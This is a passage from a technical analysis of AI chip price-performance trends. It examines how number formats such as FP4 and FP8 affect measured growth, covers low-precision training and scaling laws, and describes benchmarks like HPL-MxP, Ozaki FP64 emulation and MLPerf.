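performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, the result rose from about 560 billion to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, in 2025 dollars. A fitted line gives growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, growth is 45% a year.

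Almost all of the growth came in the second half of the period. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and H200. It then roughly doubled each year as they moved to Blackwell. In Epoch AI's data, Blackwell's share of spending was 20% in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. A three-year series with one large shift is weak evidence of the long-run rate. Starting or ending the series a year earlier would change the result considerably, and resampling the same twelve quarters does not capture that uncertainty.

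Prices also affect the trend. The H100's performance per dollar rose by 25% over the three years, although the chip stayed the same, because Epoch AI lowered its assumed price from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation accounted for the rest. Google's and Amazon's chips look cheap partly because Epoch AI uses what those companies pay their suppliers, whereas NVIDIA's prices include its own profit. Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, compared with 2.3 times for NVIDIA's GB300. A shift in spending towards Google's chips would therefore raise the average even if no chip improved.

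### Two hundred P100s

Epoch AI compares the GB300, the version of the B300 that NVIDIA sells in racks, with the P100 of 2016 to show the long-term gain. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price after adjusting for inflation and "delivers roughly 200 times the performance", which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Epoch AI doesn't give either chip's throughput in this comparison, but the GB300's TPP can be calculated from Epoch AI's price data.

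At its 2025 price of $26,000, an H100 provides 0.609 units of TPP per dollar (15,832 ÷ 26,000). Epoch AI rates the GB300 at 2.33 times that, or 1.42 units per dollar. Multiplying 1.42 by about $43,150, the geometric mean of Epoch AI's $38,000 to $49,000 price range for the GB300, gives a TPP of about 61,000. The chip's specified TPP is 60,000 in FP4 and 40,000 in FP8, so Epoch AI must be using FP4. The same steps give about 39,900 for the GB200, whose TPP is 40,000 in either format, so the method appears sound.

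The P100 has no matrix units, and its fastest version performs 21.2 trillion FP16 operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 339. NVIDIA also sold a slower PCIe card, rated at 18.7 trillion, with a TPP of 299. The table shows how many P100s equal one GB300 in each case.

| GB300 format | GB300's TPP | Compared with the faster P100 | Compared with the PCIe P100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 60,000 | 177 | 201 |
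| FP8 or BF16 | 40,000 | 118 | 134 |

Epoch AI's figure matches a comparison of the GB300's FP4 rating with the slower P100. In FP8, the GB300 would equal 134 of those P100s and be about 24 times as cost-effective, rather than 37 times. A third of the claimed performance therefore depends on running programs in FP4. TPP is meant to cancel out the effect of shorter numbers, but it does so only when halving the bits doubles the rate, and moving from FP8 to FP4 on the B300 triples the rate.

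The same rating raises the 49% growth rate, because the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in late 2025. We can measure this effect by rebuilding the series from Epoch AI's table of spending and relative performance per dollar. A line through the original values reproduces the 49% rate. If we reduce only the GB300's values by a third, to its FP8 rating, growth falls to 40% a year, or a doubling about every two years.

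That is still within Epoch AI's interval, but the ranking of the two Blackwell chips changes. The GB300 offers 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200 when both are rated in FP4, but 12% less when they are rated in FP8, because it costs more and runs no faster in that format.

### Chain-linking

Chain-linking, a general method from price statistics, can join measurements in different number formats. Price statisticians use it when shops replace one model of television with another. If both models are on sale in the same month, the statisticians can follow the old model's price up to that month and the new model's price from then on, so the difference in price between the two models never enters the index.

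The analyst follows whichever format developers commonly use at the time. When they move from format *f* to format *g*, the analyst switches at a chip that lists both:

growth = *P*_f(splice chip) / *P*_f(first chip) × *P*_g(last chip) / *P*_g(splice chip)

Suppose developers used 16-bit formats until the H100 and then switched to FP8. From the V100 of 2017 to the H100, 16-bit matrix throughput rose from 125 to 989 trillion operations per second, a factor of 7.9. From the H100 to Rubin, FP8 throughput rose by a factor of 8.8. Multiplying the two factors gives a chain-linked gain of 70. Dividing Rubin's FP8 rate by the V100's FP16 rate gives 140, because that ratio also includes the doubling in the H100's throughput from switching to FP8. Using 16-bit rates throughout gives 32.

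Comparing the V100 and Rubin by TPP also gives a factor of 70. The two methods agree here because FP8 is exactly twice as fast as BF16 on the H100. In effect, chain-linking converts between formats using the splice chip's speed in each, whereas TPP always uses their bit widths.

The choice of splice chip can change the measured growth. For example, developers might move from FP8 to NVFP4 between the H100 and Rubin.

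| Splice chip | FP8 gain up to the splice | NVFP4 gain after it | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| Rubin | 8.8 | – | 8.8 |

Splicing at the B300 leaves out that chip's 50% gain in FP4, because the series uses FP8 until then. This lowers measured annual growth between the H100 and Rubin from 72% to 56%. An analyst can make the result less sensitive to the choice of chip by averaging over several chips that list both formats, and can choose the splice date from evidence of which formats developers use.

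Chain-linking also leaves out all the gains developers get from changing format. If an FP8 operation does the same job as a BF16 one, a program that moves from BF16 to FP8 on an H100 can run up to twice as fast. The series that counts all operations equally includes this speed-up in full. If an 8-bit operation is worth between half a 16-bit operation and a whole one, the true gain from the V100 to Rubin is between 70-fold and 140-fold.

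### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on which programs will run on the chips, or on what a regulator wants to limit.

| Measure | Rubin, in H100s | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| All operations alike (*k* = 0) | 17.7 | An upper limit for programs that can move to the shortest format |
| CTP's word-length weights | 15.9 | Reading export records from before 2006 |
| TPP (*k* = 1) | 8.8 | Legal limits on chips whose future use is unknown |
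| H100-equivalents | 8.8 | Adding up chips that will run 8-bit programs |
| Chain-linking | 5.9 or 8.8 | Long series during which developers change format |
| Multiplier cost (*k* = 2) | 4.1 | Estimating how much multiplier circuitry a chip can use at once |
| BF16 alone | 4.0 | Programs that stay in 16-bit formats |
| APP | 0.5 | Scientific work in 64-bit arithmetic |

TPP suits export controls because a regulator cannot know which format a foreign buyer will use, and a chipmaker cannot lower the score by omitting a format from the data sheet if another format scores as high. It is less suited to measuring growth because the highest-scoring format can change from one chip to the next. Analysts publishing a TPP series can guard against this by listing the format behind each value and repeating the calculation in BF16 and FP8.

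## What a low-precision operation is worth in training and running models

Bit-weighted measures assume that a shorter operation is worth less, and chain-linking avoids the question. Developers can measure the difference by training the same model in two formats and comparing speed and quality. The result is an exchange rate between the formats:

exchange rate = speed-up × share of training compute retained

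The first factor, the speed-up, is how many times faster the whole training program runs. The second factor expresses lost quality as lost computation. Developers judge a language model in training by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). If a run in the coarser format ends with the loss that the finer format would have reached with 90% of the computation, the second factor is 0.9. An exchange rate above 1 means the speed-up outweighs the lost quality.

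Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, published all the numbers for a move from BF16 to FP8. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters (learned weights) on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, using RTX 5090 consumer cards. In paired test runs at five model sizes, FP8 raised the loss by 0.0031 to 0.0039. Using their fitted curve of loss against computation, they converted this to 98.0% of compute retained. Throughput rose 1.36-fold, and they put the exchange rate at 1.34.

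The card's peak rate in FP8 is twice its BF16 rate, so about a third of the extra peak throughput became faster progress in training. Nearly all of the shortfall is because the program as a whole did not run twice as fast, and very little is due to the loss of precision.

### How training in few bits works

Most layers of a language model multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights. Training such a layer takes three matrix products. One calculates the layer's output. The other two, in the backward pass, calculate gradients, which show how the loss would change if the layer's inputs or weights changed. In the method NVIDIA describes in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the chip rounds the inputs of all three products to 4 bits and returns the results in BF16 or FP32.

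Much of the remaining work stays in BF16 or FP32, including attention, normalization and the final layer that scores possible next tokens. The optimizer, which adjusts the weights, keeps a master copy of each weight in FP32, and the chip rounds from that copy for each multiplication. Most updates are far smaller than the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values, so rounding would erase them if the 4-bit copy were the only one. NVIDIA also keeps about 15% of the matrix layers in higher precision, mostly at the end of the network. When all the matrix layers used FP4, training diverged, meaning the loss stopped falling and rose.

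The block scales of 4-bit formats cause a problem in training that doesn't arise when running a finished model. The forward pass reads the weight matrix along its rows, and the backward pass reads it along its columns. If each block covered part of a row in one pass and part of a column in the other, the same weight could round to two different values, and the backward pass would compute gradients for a slightly different network. NVIDIA therefore uses one scale for each 16-by-16 square of weights, so that each weight rounds to the same value in both passes.

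Outliers are another problem, because one very large number forces a large scale on its whole block and leaves the small numbers with few usable values. A Hadamard transform spreads the large number out by adding and subtracting the members of a group in fixed patterns. For example, it turns the group 12, 1, 1, 0 into 7, 6, 6, 5. If the chip transforms both inputs of a matrix product the same way, the transforms cancel and the product is unchanged apart from rounding. NVIDIA uses the transform only for the weight gradients, with groups of 16 and some signs flipped at random.

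Gradients also need a different kind of rounding. Suppose a scaled gradient is 0.2, which lies between the FP4 values 0 and 0.5. Rounding to the nearest value always gives 0, so many small gradients would disappear. Stochastic rounding gives 0 with 60% probability and 0.5 with 40% probability, so the average is still 0.2. In the forward pass, the extra noise does more harm than the bias it removes, so NVIDIA rounds weights and activations (the intermediate results that pass between layers) to the nearest value.

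### Work that stays in high precision

If a share *f* of the work, measured by the time it takes in BF16, moves to a format that runs *s* times as fast, the program as a whole speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Luo and colleagues trained their model with 72% of the matrix arithmetic in FP8 and 28% in BF16. The table applies the formula to that split, using NVIDIA's peak FP4 rates for its Blackwell chips.

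| Format for 72% of the work | Speed relative to BF16 | Speed-up of the whole program |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 2 | 1.56 |
| FP4 on a B200 | 4 | 2.17 |
| FP4 on a B300 | 6 | 2.50 |
| Infinitely fast | – | 3.57 |

Going from FP8 to FP4 on a B300 triples the peak rate but speeds up this program by only 60%. Large models usually have a smaller share of work outside the matrix layers than the model Luo and colleagues used. Their model is small and has a large vocabulary, so the final layer alone needs as much computation as several ordinary layers. But 4-bit methods also keep some matrix layers in BF16 that could run in FP8.

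Actual speed-ups are lower than the formula gives, because the chip also has to find scales, round numbers and rearrange them in memory. Luo and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.36, where the formula gives 1.56. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, timed an 8-billion-parameter model on Blackwell hardware at 18,800 tokens per second per GPU in BF16 and 27,600 in NVFP4 with NVIDIA's standard software, which is 1.47 times as fast. Custom software that combines rounding with neighbouring steps reached 37,200 in MXFP4, or 1.98 times the BF16 speed. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), the report on a smaller model, gives a speed-up of only about 1.2 with NVIDIA's software. Training has therefore run 1.2 to 2 times as fast as in BF16, although the peak rate is four to six times as high.

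### The 2024 scaling law

Researchers predict the other half of the exchange rate, the compute retained, with scaling laws. These are formulas fitted to many small training runs that estimate the loss of a larger one. A common form is

*L* = *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β + *E*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are fitted constants.

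Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that a model trained with *P*-bit numbers behaves like a smaller model trained in full precision. They replaced *N* with an effective number of parameters:

*N*_eff = *N* × (1 − e^(−*P*/γ))³

The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube appears because rounding the weights, rounding the activations and rounding the stored results of attention each contribute one factor. Kumar and colleagues fitted the law to 465 models with 30 million to 220 million parameters, trained on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens. They rounded numbers to 3- to 12-bit integers only in the forward pass, and later checked the predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

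Kumar and colleagues assumed that compute is proportional to *N* × *D* × *P*, so halving the bits halves the compute. The best precision then maximizes the number of effective parameters per unit of compute, which is proportional to (1 − e^(−*P*/γ))³ / *P*. That expression doesn't contain the compute budget, so the best precision is the same for small and large runs. They put it at 7 to 8 bits. They also estimated that training below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large to reach the same loss.

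A γ of about 4 reproduces both estimates, and the table shows what the law implies at that value. The last column gives the exchange rate against 16 bits for a developer who adjusts model size to suit the format.

| Bits | Share of parameters that count | Exchange rate against 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.37 |
| 6 | 47% | 1.32 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.07 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.83 |

By this law, a developer who moved from 8 bits to 4 would lose about 22% of the useful work per unit of cost, even if the speed doubled. Kumar and colleagues warned that they had tested only one architecture and measured only loss, and that halving the bits usually gives less than twice the speed. If a developer fixes the model's size in advance and adds only data, the best precision rises with the logarithm of the budget instead of staying constant.

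### Later laws

The estimate of 7 to 8 bits did not last, because it depended on how the 2024 experiments rounded numbers. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula fitted low-precision floating-point runs poorly, and derived a new one that treats exponent bits, mantissa bits and block size separately. Under the new formula, adding training data beyond a certain point makes a low-precision model worse. *QuEST* (2025) kept the idea of effective parameters but used a better training method. In its tests on models of 30 million to 800 million parameters, 4 bits gave the best results for a given amount of compute, slightly ahead of 3 bits.

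*Quartet* (2025) fitted separate effects for rounding in the forward and backward passes. Rounding in the forward pass acts like a loss of parameters, and in the backward pass like a loss of training data. The paper estimates that an FP4 forward pass is the best choice for models with the size and amount of training data of Llama 3 or Qwen2.5.

The scaling laws from Kumar and colleagues, *QuEST* and *Quartet* assume that rounding only reduces the effective number of parameters or tokens, so a developer can always make up for it with a bigger model or more data. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) reject this assumption in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*. They add two error terms, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass, that stay the same however large the run becomes.

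They illustrate the forward error with a model that has a single weight, θ. The loss is (θ − 1/4)², and the chip rounds θ to a whole number before using it. The best rounded value is 0, with a loss of 1/16. But the gradient at 0 pushes θ up until it rounds to 1, and the gradient at 1 pushes it back down. The rounded weight therefore repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 indefinitely. The average loss is 3/16, and longer training does not reduce it.

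Kim and colleagues tested the law on 375 runs with up to 0.9 billion parameters and 35.8 billion tokens, and on published runs from *Quartet*. The law's squared prediction errors were 1.6 to 11 times smaller than those of *Quartet*'s law. Leaving out the forward error term roughly tripled the law's squared errors. This is good evidence that something like the persistent error exists at this scale.

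With the new terms, the best precision does depend on the budget, contrary to the earlier conclusion. As a run grows, the other parts of the loss shrink and the persistent error matters more. If NVFP4 runs three times as fast as BF16, and MXFP8 (an 8-bit format with block scales) runs 1.8 times as fast as BF16, the law predicts that MXFP8 is the better choice for the forward pass above about 10²⁰ operations, and for both passes above about 5 × 10²². The largest test run took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual count of six per parameter per token, so the second threshold is about 250 times the size of that run.

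Theory alone doesn't settle whether the floor is real. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of training with stochastic rounding, concludes that low precision need not create one. Kim and colleagues assume deterministic rounding in the forward pass, which NVIDIA's method also uses, so their law is closer to current practice.

### Large training runs

Full-size runs are a better test than extrapolation, and FP8 has passed that test. The Chinese company DeepSeek used FP8 to train DeepSeek-V3, which *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites as proof that 8-bit formats work for the largest language models. NVIDIA used an FP8 run of 10 trillion tokens as the baseline for its first long 4-bit run.

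Since then, 4-bit training runs have grown quickly. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared several methods on two models and combined the best parts of each. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest documented run in NVFP4. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) also used 4-bit numbers for attention and the optimizer, in a smaller model. The table shows how far each run's loss was above the baseline. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and these are called its "active" parameters.

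| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Format | Baseline | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | FP8 | just over 1.5% |
| Same | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | 1.5% |
| Same | 8 billion | 1 trillion | MXFP4 | BF16 | 2.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | under 0.81% |
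| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 branches | under 0.4% |
| Hu | 8 billion | 160 billion | NVFP4 | BF16 | 1.34% |
| Hu | 8 billion | 160 billion | MXFP4 | BF16 | 2.11% |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | FP4 | BF16 | 0.84% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 billion | 2 billion | MXFP4, simulated | BF16 | 0.2% |

The short runs at the bottom are weak evidence. *Full-Stack FP4* stopped at 64 billion tokens, but Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. Their 8-billion-parameter model, with every matrix layer in NVFP4, trained normally until it diverged after 300 billion tokens.

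Wang and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker AMD, also report that MXFP4 needed 20% more steps to reach a target loss, and that a technique that stops weights from flipping between neighbouring values cut this excess to 5%. But they checked the loss only every 768 steps, and 5% is exactly one such interval, so the true excess could be close to zero or nearly 10%.

The gap for Nemotron 3 Ultra is the smallest of the long runs, but its baseline is different. NVIDIA took copies of the 4-bit model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to BF16 and trained each for another 74 billion tokens, rather than training a second model of that size from the start. The gap therefore leaves out any damage that such a short stretch can't repair. The run took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 100 times the level above which MXFP8 is the better choice under the law from Kim and colleagues. The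 two results are compatible, because the law predicts only that 8-bit training would have made better use of the same budget, not that NVFP4 training would fail. Nobody has published the matched pair of runs that would test that prediction.

Loss gaps of this size have little visible effect on most tests of ability. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the FP8 version. It scored slightly higher in mathematics (86.9% against 86.2%) and lower in programming (56.7% against 59.5%), though NVIDIA suspects the programming gap is noise.

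A developer can also close much of the gap by finishing in BF16, because the gap widens towards the end of training, when the optimizer takes smaller steps. Training of Dory1.0-4B switched to BF16 after 4.5 trillion of a planned 6 trillion tokens. With a speed-up of 1.2 times on the first three quarters and none on the rest, the whole run was only about 14% faster.

### An exchange rate from FP8 to FP4

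No one has published a complete rate for the step from FP8 to FP4, but NVIDIA's experiments supply the parts. In the 8-billion-parameter test, MXFP4 ended with a loss 1 percentage point worse than NVFP4's and needed 36% more tokens to catch up. If every percentage point costs the same factor, a run with a gap of *g* points retains this share of its compute:

share retained = 1.36^(−*g*)

For the 12-billion-parameter model, the gap between NVFP4 and FP8 was about 1.5 points, which gives 63%. The B200 runs FP4 at twice the FP8 rate and the B300 runs it at three times the FP8 rate, so the exchange rate for the matrix products alone is 2 × 0.63 = 1.26 on the B200 and 3 × 0.63 = 1.89 on the B300.

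If a program does 28% of its work in BF16, moving the rest from FP8 to FP4 speeds up the whole program by factors of only 1.39 and 1.60, and the exchange rates fall to 0.88 and 1.01. The table repeats the calculation with gaps close to those in the newer runs. Those gaps are relative to BF16 baselines, so the gaps relative to FP8 should be slightly smaller.

| Loss gap | Compute retained | Matrix products, B200 | Matrix products, B300 | Whole program, B200 | Whole program, B300 |
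|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 63% | 1.26 | 1.89 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| 0.8% | 78% | 1.56 | 2.35 | 1.09 | 1.25 |
| 0.4% | 88% | 1.77 | 2.65 | 1.23 | 1.41 |

With the 2025 method, FP4 training was at best about even with FP8 for a program like this one. The newer methods make it worthwhile, with a gain of 9% to 41%, compared with a rise of 100% or 200% in the peak rate. A large model with less work outside its matrix layers would fall between the two pairs of columns, not counting the overhead of rounding and scaling.

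The weakest input is the 36%, which comes from one model at one length of training. That model had already been trained on 125 tokens per parameter, and a developer who enlarged it as well as adding data might have caught up with less extra compute. In longer runs, where extra data helps less, making up each percentage point could take more compute.

Total processing performance counts an FP4 operation as half an FP8 operation. By these figures, an FP4 operation is worth between 63% and 88% of an FP8 operation in training. If the FP8 operations caused all of the 2% loss that Luo and colleagues measured, each was worth about 97% of a BF16 operation. Weighting operations by bit width therefore undervalues low-precision operations that a program can use, and overvalues a chip's peak performance when much of the program can't use them.

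### Running models in 4 bits

Running a finished model, or inference, involves only the forward pass, so there are no gradients for rounding to distort. Apart from any gain in arithmetic speed, rounding the weights also reduces the amount of data the chip must read from memory. That reading usually limits the speed of a chip that produces text for a few users at a time, and 4-bit weights require about a quarter as much of it as BF16 weights.

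The simplest method is to train in BF16 and round the weights afterwards. Kumar and colleagues found that the resulting loss in model quality grows exponentially as the number of bits falls, and also grows with the amount of training data per parameter. Their explanation is that a model trained on more data stores more information in each weight. Past some point, further training makes the rounded model worse even as the original improves. This matters because developers often train small models on far more data than is efficient for training, to reduce the cost of running them. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, for example, was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

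Recent losses from lower precision are nevertheless small. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that converting its models to NVFP4 lowered the average score on seven benchmarks by 0.6 points for the 375-billion-parameter version and 1.1 points for the 32-billion one. With weights kept at 4 bits, the average on three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit activations and 0.07 points with 8-bit ones, and rose by 0.75 points with 16-bit ones. The developers conclude that the loss comes from the activations. But rounding weights should not improve a model, so the 0.75-point rise suggests that noise in these scores is about as large as the effect. The tests also used short texts, and errors could build up over longer ones.

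All three versions save the same memory, but only the first can use the chip's FP4 rate, because Blackwell multiplies in FP4 only if both inputs have 4 bits. A "4-bit model" may therefore gain nothing from a higher FP4 peak. For example, the developer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash released it with MXFP4 weights in its expert layers, which hold most of the parameters, but with 8-bit activations, according to *VR-SparseQuant* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B also stores its expert weights in MXFP4.

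Developers can train such models to adapt to low-precision weights before release. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek did this after the main stage of training. The optimizer kept master weights in FP32, which the software rounded to MXFP4 and then converted to FP8 for multiplication. The model therefore adapted to 4-bit weights, but the multiplications during training ran in 8 bits.

### How quickly developers change format

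The exchange rate affects a growth trend only once developers use the new format. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) traced adoption in training. For 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025, it used a language model to search technical reports and code for the training format, which it found for 272. FP16 and BF16 each reached half of models by about the third year and became the default within five years. Epoch AI projected that FP8 could be standard by around 2028 and that 4-bit training might follow.

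A check against 194 hand-labelled entries found only 8 errors, so mislabelling is a minor concern compared with missing data. The format is unknown for two thirds of the models in the sample, and many leading developers have stopped publishing such details. Epoch AI also found that training runs that adopt a new format early tend to be among the largest of their year, so the share of computation done in that format may be higher than the share of models using it.

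Newer evidence suggests that the projection was, if anything, cautious. By September 2025, NVIDIA was calling FP8 training "now widely adopted", although it sells the chips that benefit. A university group has since trained a model in FP8 on consumer cards for less than $7,000, so FP8 training no longer requires a large company's engineers. Four-bit training moved faster than Epoch AI's sequence implied. Nemotron 3 Ultra appeared about a year after the projection, and the Dory developers used the same type of method a few months later. These are individual cases, and NVIDIA either carried out most of the long 4-bit runs or supplied software for them. An analyst who chain-links formats by actual use could reasonably switch from 16-bit to FP8 rates between 2025 and 2028, but lacks a comparable count of models for dating a switch to FP4.

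## Measuring finished work instead of operations

An exchange rate between FP8 and FP4 applies to one program on one kind of chip, so it can't serve as a general measure of progress. Timing a finished task removes the need for such a rate. The tester sets the task and the required accuracy, lets each machine use any number format that meets it, and measures how long the machine takes. A faster format then improves the result only by as much as it shortens the task.

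### Linpack and HPL-MxP

The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by their speed on one task, High-Performance Linpack (HPL). HPL solves *n* equations in *n* unknowns, where nearly every unknown appears in every equation. Eliminating the unknowns one by one takes about ⅔*n*³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the running time. Operators choose *n*, usually as large as memory allows. The rules require 64-bit arithmetic and exclude programs that solve the equations in a shorter format and then refine the answer.

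A companion test, HPL-MxP, lets the machine do the elimination in a lower-precision format. This gives a rough answer, which the machine then corrects until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one.

The equation 7*x* = 22 shows how the correction works. Suppose the low-precision stage finds that 1/7 is about 0.14. The first answer is 22 × 0.14 = 3.08. Putting it back into the equation gives 21.56, which is 0.44 too small, so the machine adds 0.44 × 0.14 and gets 3.1416. Another round gives 3.142832, close to the true value of 3.142857. Each round cuts the error by a factor of 50, even though the machine keeps using 0.14 for 1/7, as long as it calculates the shortfall accurately.

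With *n* equations, a round of correction takes about 4*n*² operations. For a million equations, the elimination takes about 170,000 times as many operations as one round of correction, so nearly all the work runs in the fast format. Both tests use the same operation count to score a machine on the same equations, regardless of how many operations it performs. The ratio of the two scores is therefore the speed-up from using shorter numbers, as long as the problems are similar in size.

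The table gives scores from June 2026, in quintillions (10¹⁸) of operations per second. The HPL scores come from TOP500 (2026), and the HPL-MxP scores for Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan come from IT-Online, a technology news site.

| Machine | HPL | HPL-MxP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan, US | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Frontier, US | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
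| Aurora, US | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |

LineShine is 22% faster than El Capitan when all the arithmetic must be 64-bit, but less than half as fast when lower-precision arithmetic is allowed and only the answer must have 64-bit accuracy. LineShine has no GPUs, and its processors gain less from short formats than El Capitan's do. The list's largest ratio of mixed-precision speed to 64-bit speed is 24.4, for CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from NVIDIA B200s. A B200's advertised speed for 16-bit matrix operations is about 62 times its speed for 64-bit ones, so the speedup on the finished task is well under half the advertised one.

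HPL-MxP favors short formats in one respect, because its equations are easy to refine. Each has one coefficient that outweighs all the others, which keeps the rough answer close to the true one. Refinement can fail on harder equations. For example, if the first stage had estimated 1/7 as 0.3, each round of correction would have made the error 10% larger.

The task can matter even more than the number format. A third test, HPCG, also uses 64-bit numbers, but most of the coefficients in its equations are zero, as they are in many simulations of heat or fluids. The machine fetches each coefficient from memory and uses it only once or twice. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists El Capitan at 17.41 quadrillion operations per second, about 1% of its HPL score. Japan's Fugaku, which entered service in 2020, reaches 16.00 quadrillion, although El Capitan is four times as fast on HPL.

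### Emulating 64-bit multiplication

HPL-MxP needs a problem whose answer the machine can check and correct. The Ozaki scheme is more general, since it produces the matrix product itself to 64-bit accuracy using only low-precision multiplications. It works like long multiplication with large digits. Suppose a unit can multiply only two-digit numbers, and the task is 4,713 × 2,056. Splitting the numbers into 47 and 13, and 20 and 56, gives four small products:

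47 × 20 × 10,000 + (47 × 56 + 13 × 20) × 100 + 13 × 56 = 9,689,928

The answer is exact, but leaving out the last product, 728, changes it by less than 0.01%, so a calculation that needs only the leading digits can skip that product. With *s* slices per number, the full method takes *s*² products and the shortened method takes *s*(*s* + 1)/2.

Software can use a matrix unit built for short numbers to multiply matrices of 64-bit numbers. It splits each matrix into several matrices of short numbers, called slices. The unit multiplies pairs of slices, and the software scales and adds the results. An INT8 slice holds 7 bits and a sign, so eight slices cover the 53 bits of an FP64 mantissa. Eight slices per matrix make 64 pairs, but 28 of them are too small to matter and can be skipped, so one 64-bit multiplication takes 36 INT8 multiplications.

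A newer version, Ozaki-II, uses remainders instead of slices. To multiply 23 by 14, it divides each by 7, 11 and 13 and keeps the remainders, which are 2, 1 and 10 for 23, and 0, 3 and 1 for 14. Multiplying these in pairs gives 0, 3 and 10, and the only number below 1,001 (7 × 11 × 13) with those remainders is 322, the right answer. Numbers twice as long need twice as many small multiplications, whereas with slices they would need four times as many. For FP64, a sum of 4,096 products can need 119 bits. Each divisor of up to 256 supplies just under 8 bits, so 16 INT8 multiplications are enough.

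Dividing a chip's INT8 rate by 36 or 16 gives an upper limit on its emulated FP64 rate. The table compares these limits with the rates of the chips' own FP64 circuits, in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | INT8, dense | Limit with slices | Limit with remainders | FP64 circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 55 | 124 | 67 |
| B200 | 5,000 | 139 | 313 | 40 |
| B300 | 167 | 5 | 10 | 1.4 |
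| Rubin | 250 | 7 | 16 | 33 |

Actual speeds are lower. Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura, who introduced the remainder method in 2025, measured 57 to 80 trillion operations per second on NVIDIA's GH200, whose GPU is from the same generation as the H100. The higher figure is about two thirds of the limit but exceeds the peak rate of the chip's FP64 circuits.

The INT8 method became much less attractive when NVIDIA cut INT8 throughput on the B300 and Rubin. Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, had already moved the slicing method to FP8 units. DGEMM is the standard name for 64-bit matrix multiplication. Remainders were harder to move because FP8 skips some whole numbers above 16, so it can't hold most remainders exactly. Uchino and Ozaki (2026), in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*, made remainders work on FP8 units, with much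 less computation than FP8 slices need. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends both methods to 4-bit units by writing the numbers in base 13.

NVIDIA says Rubin can perform 200 trillion emulated FP64 operations per second, which is plausible. The chip performs 17,500 trillion FP8 operations per second, or about 87 for each emulated FP64 operation. An FP8 slice can hold any whole number from −16 to 16, which is enough for 5 bits, so 11 slices cover an FP64 mantissa. Multiplying two numbers split this way takes 66 FP8 multiplications, fewer than the 87 operations available.

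NVIDIA lists both the 200 trillion figure and a figure of 33 trillion for Rubin's FP64 circuits. The 33 trillion applies to any FP64 arithmetic, but the 200 trillion applies only to multiplying matrices, preferably large ones. Splitting the inputs into slices also takes time, and *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) treats that step as a separate limit on speed. All the numbers in a row share one scale, so a row that mixes very large and very small numbers needs more slices for the same accuracy. According to *Ozaki 2.5*, the existing proofs of accuracy assume that the software rounds to the nearest value, and do not automatically cover versions that cut off the extra digits.

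### MLPerf

For AI, the best-known tests of this kind are the MLPerf benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. MLPerf Inference measures how many requests a system can answer with a trained model. In the main inference division, everyone runs the same model, and its answers must earn at least 99% of the score of a high-precision reference version, or 99.9% in a stricter category.

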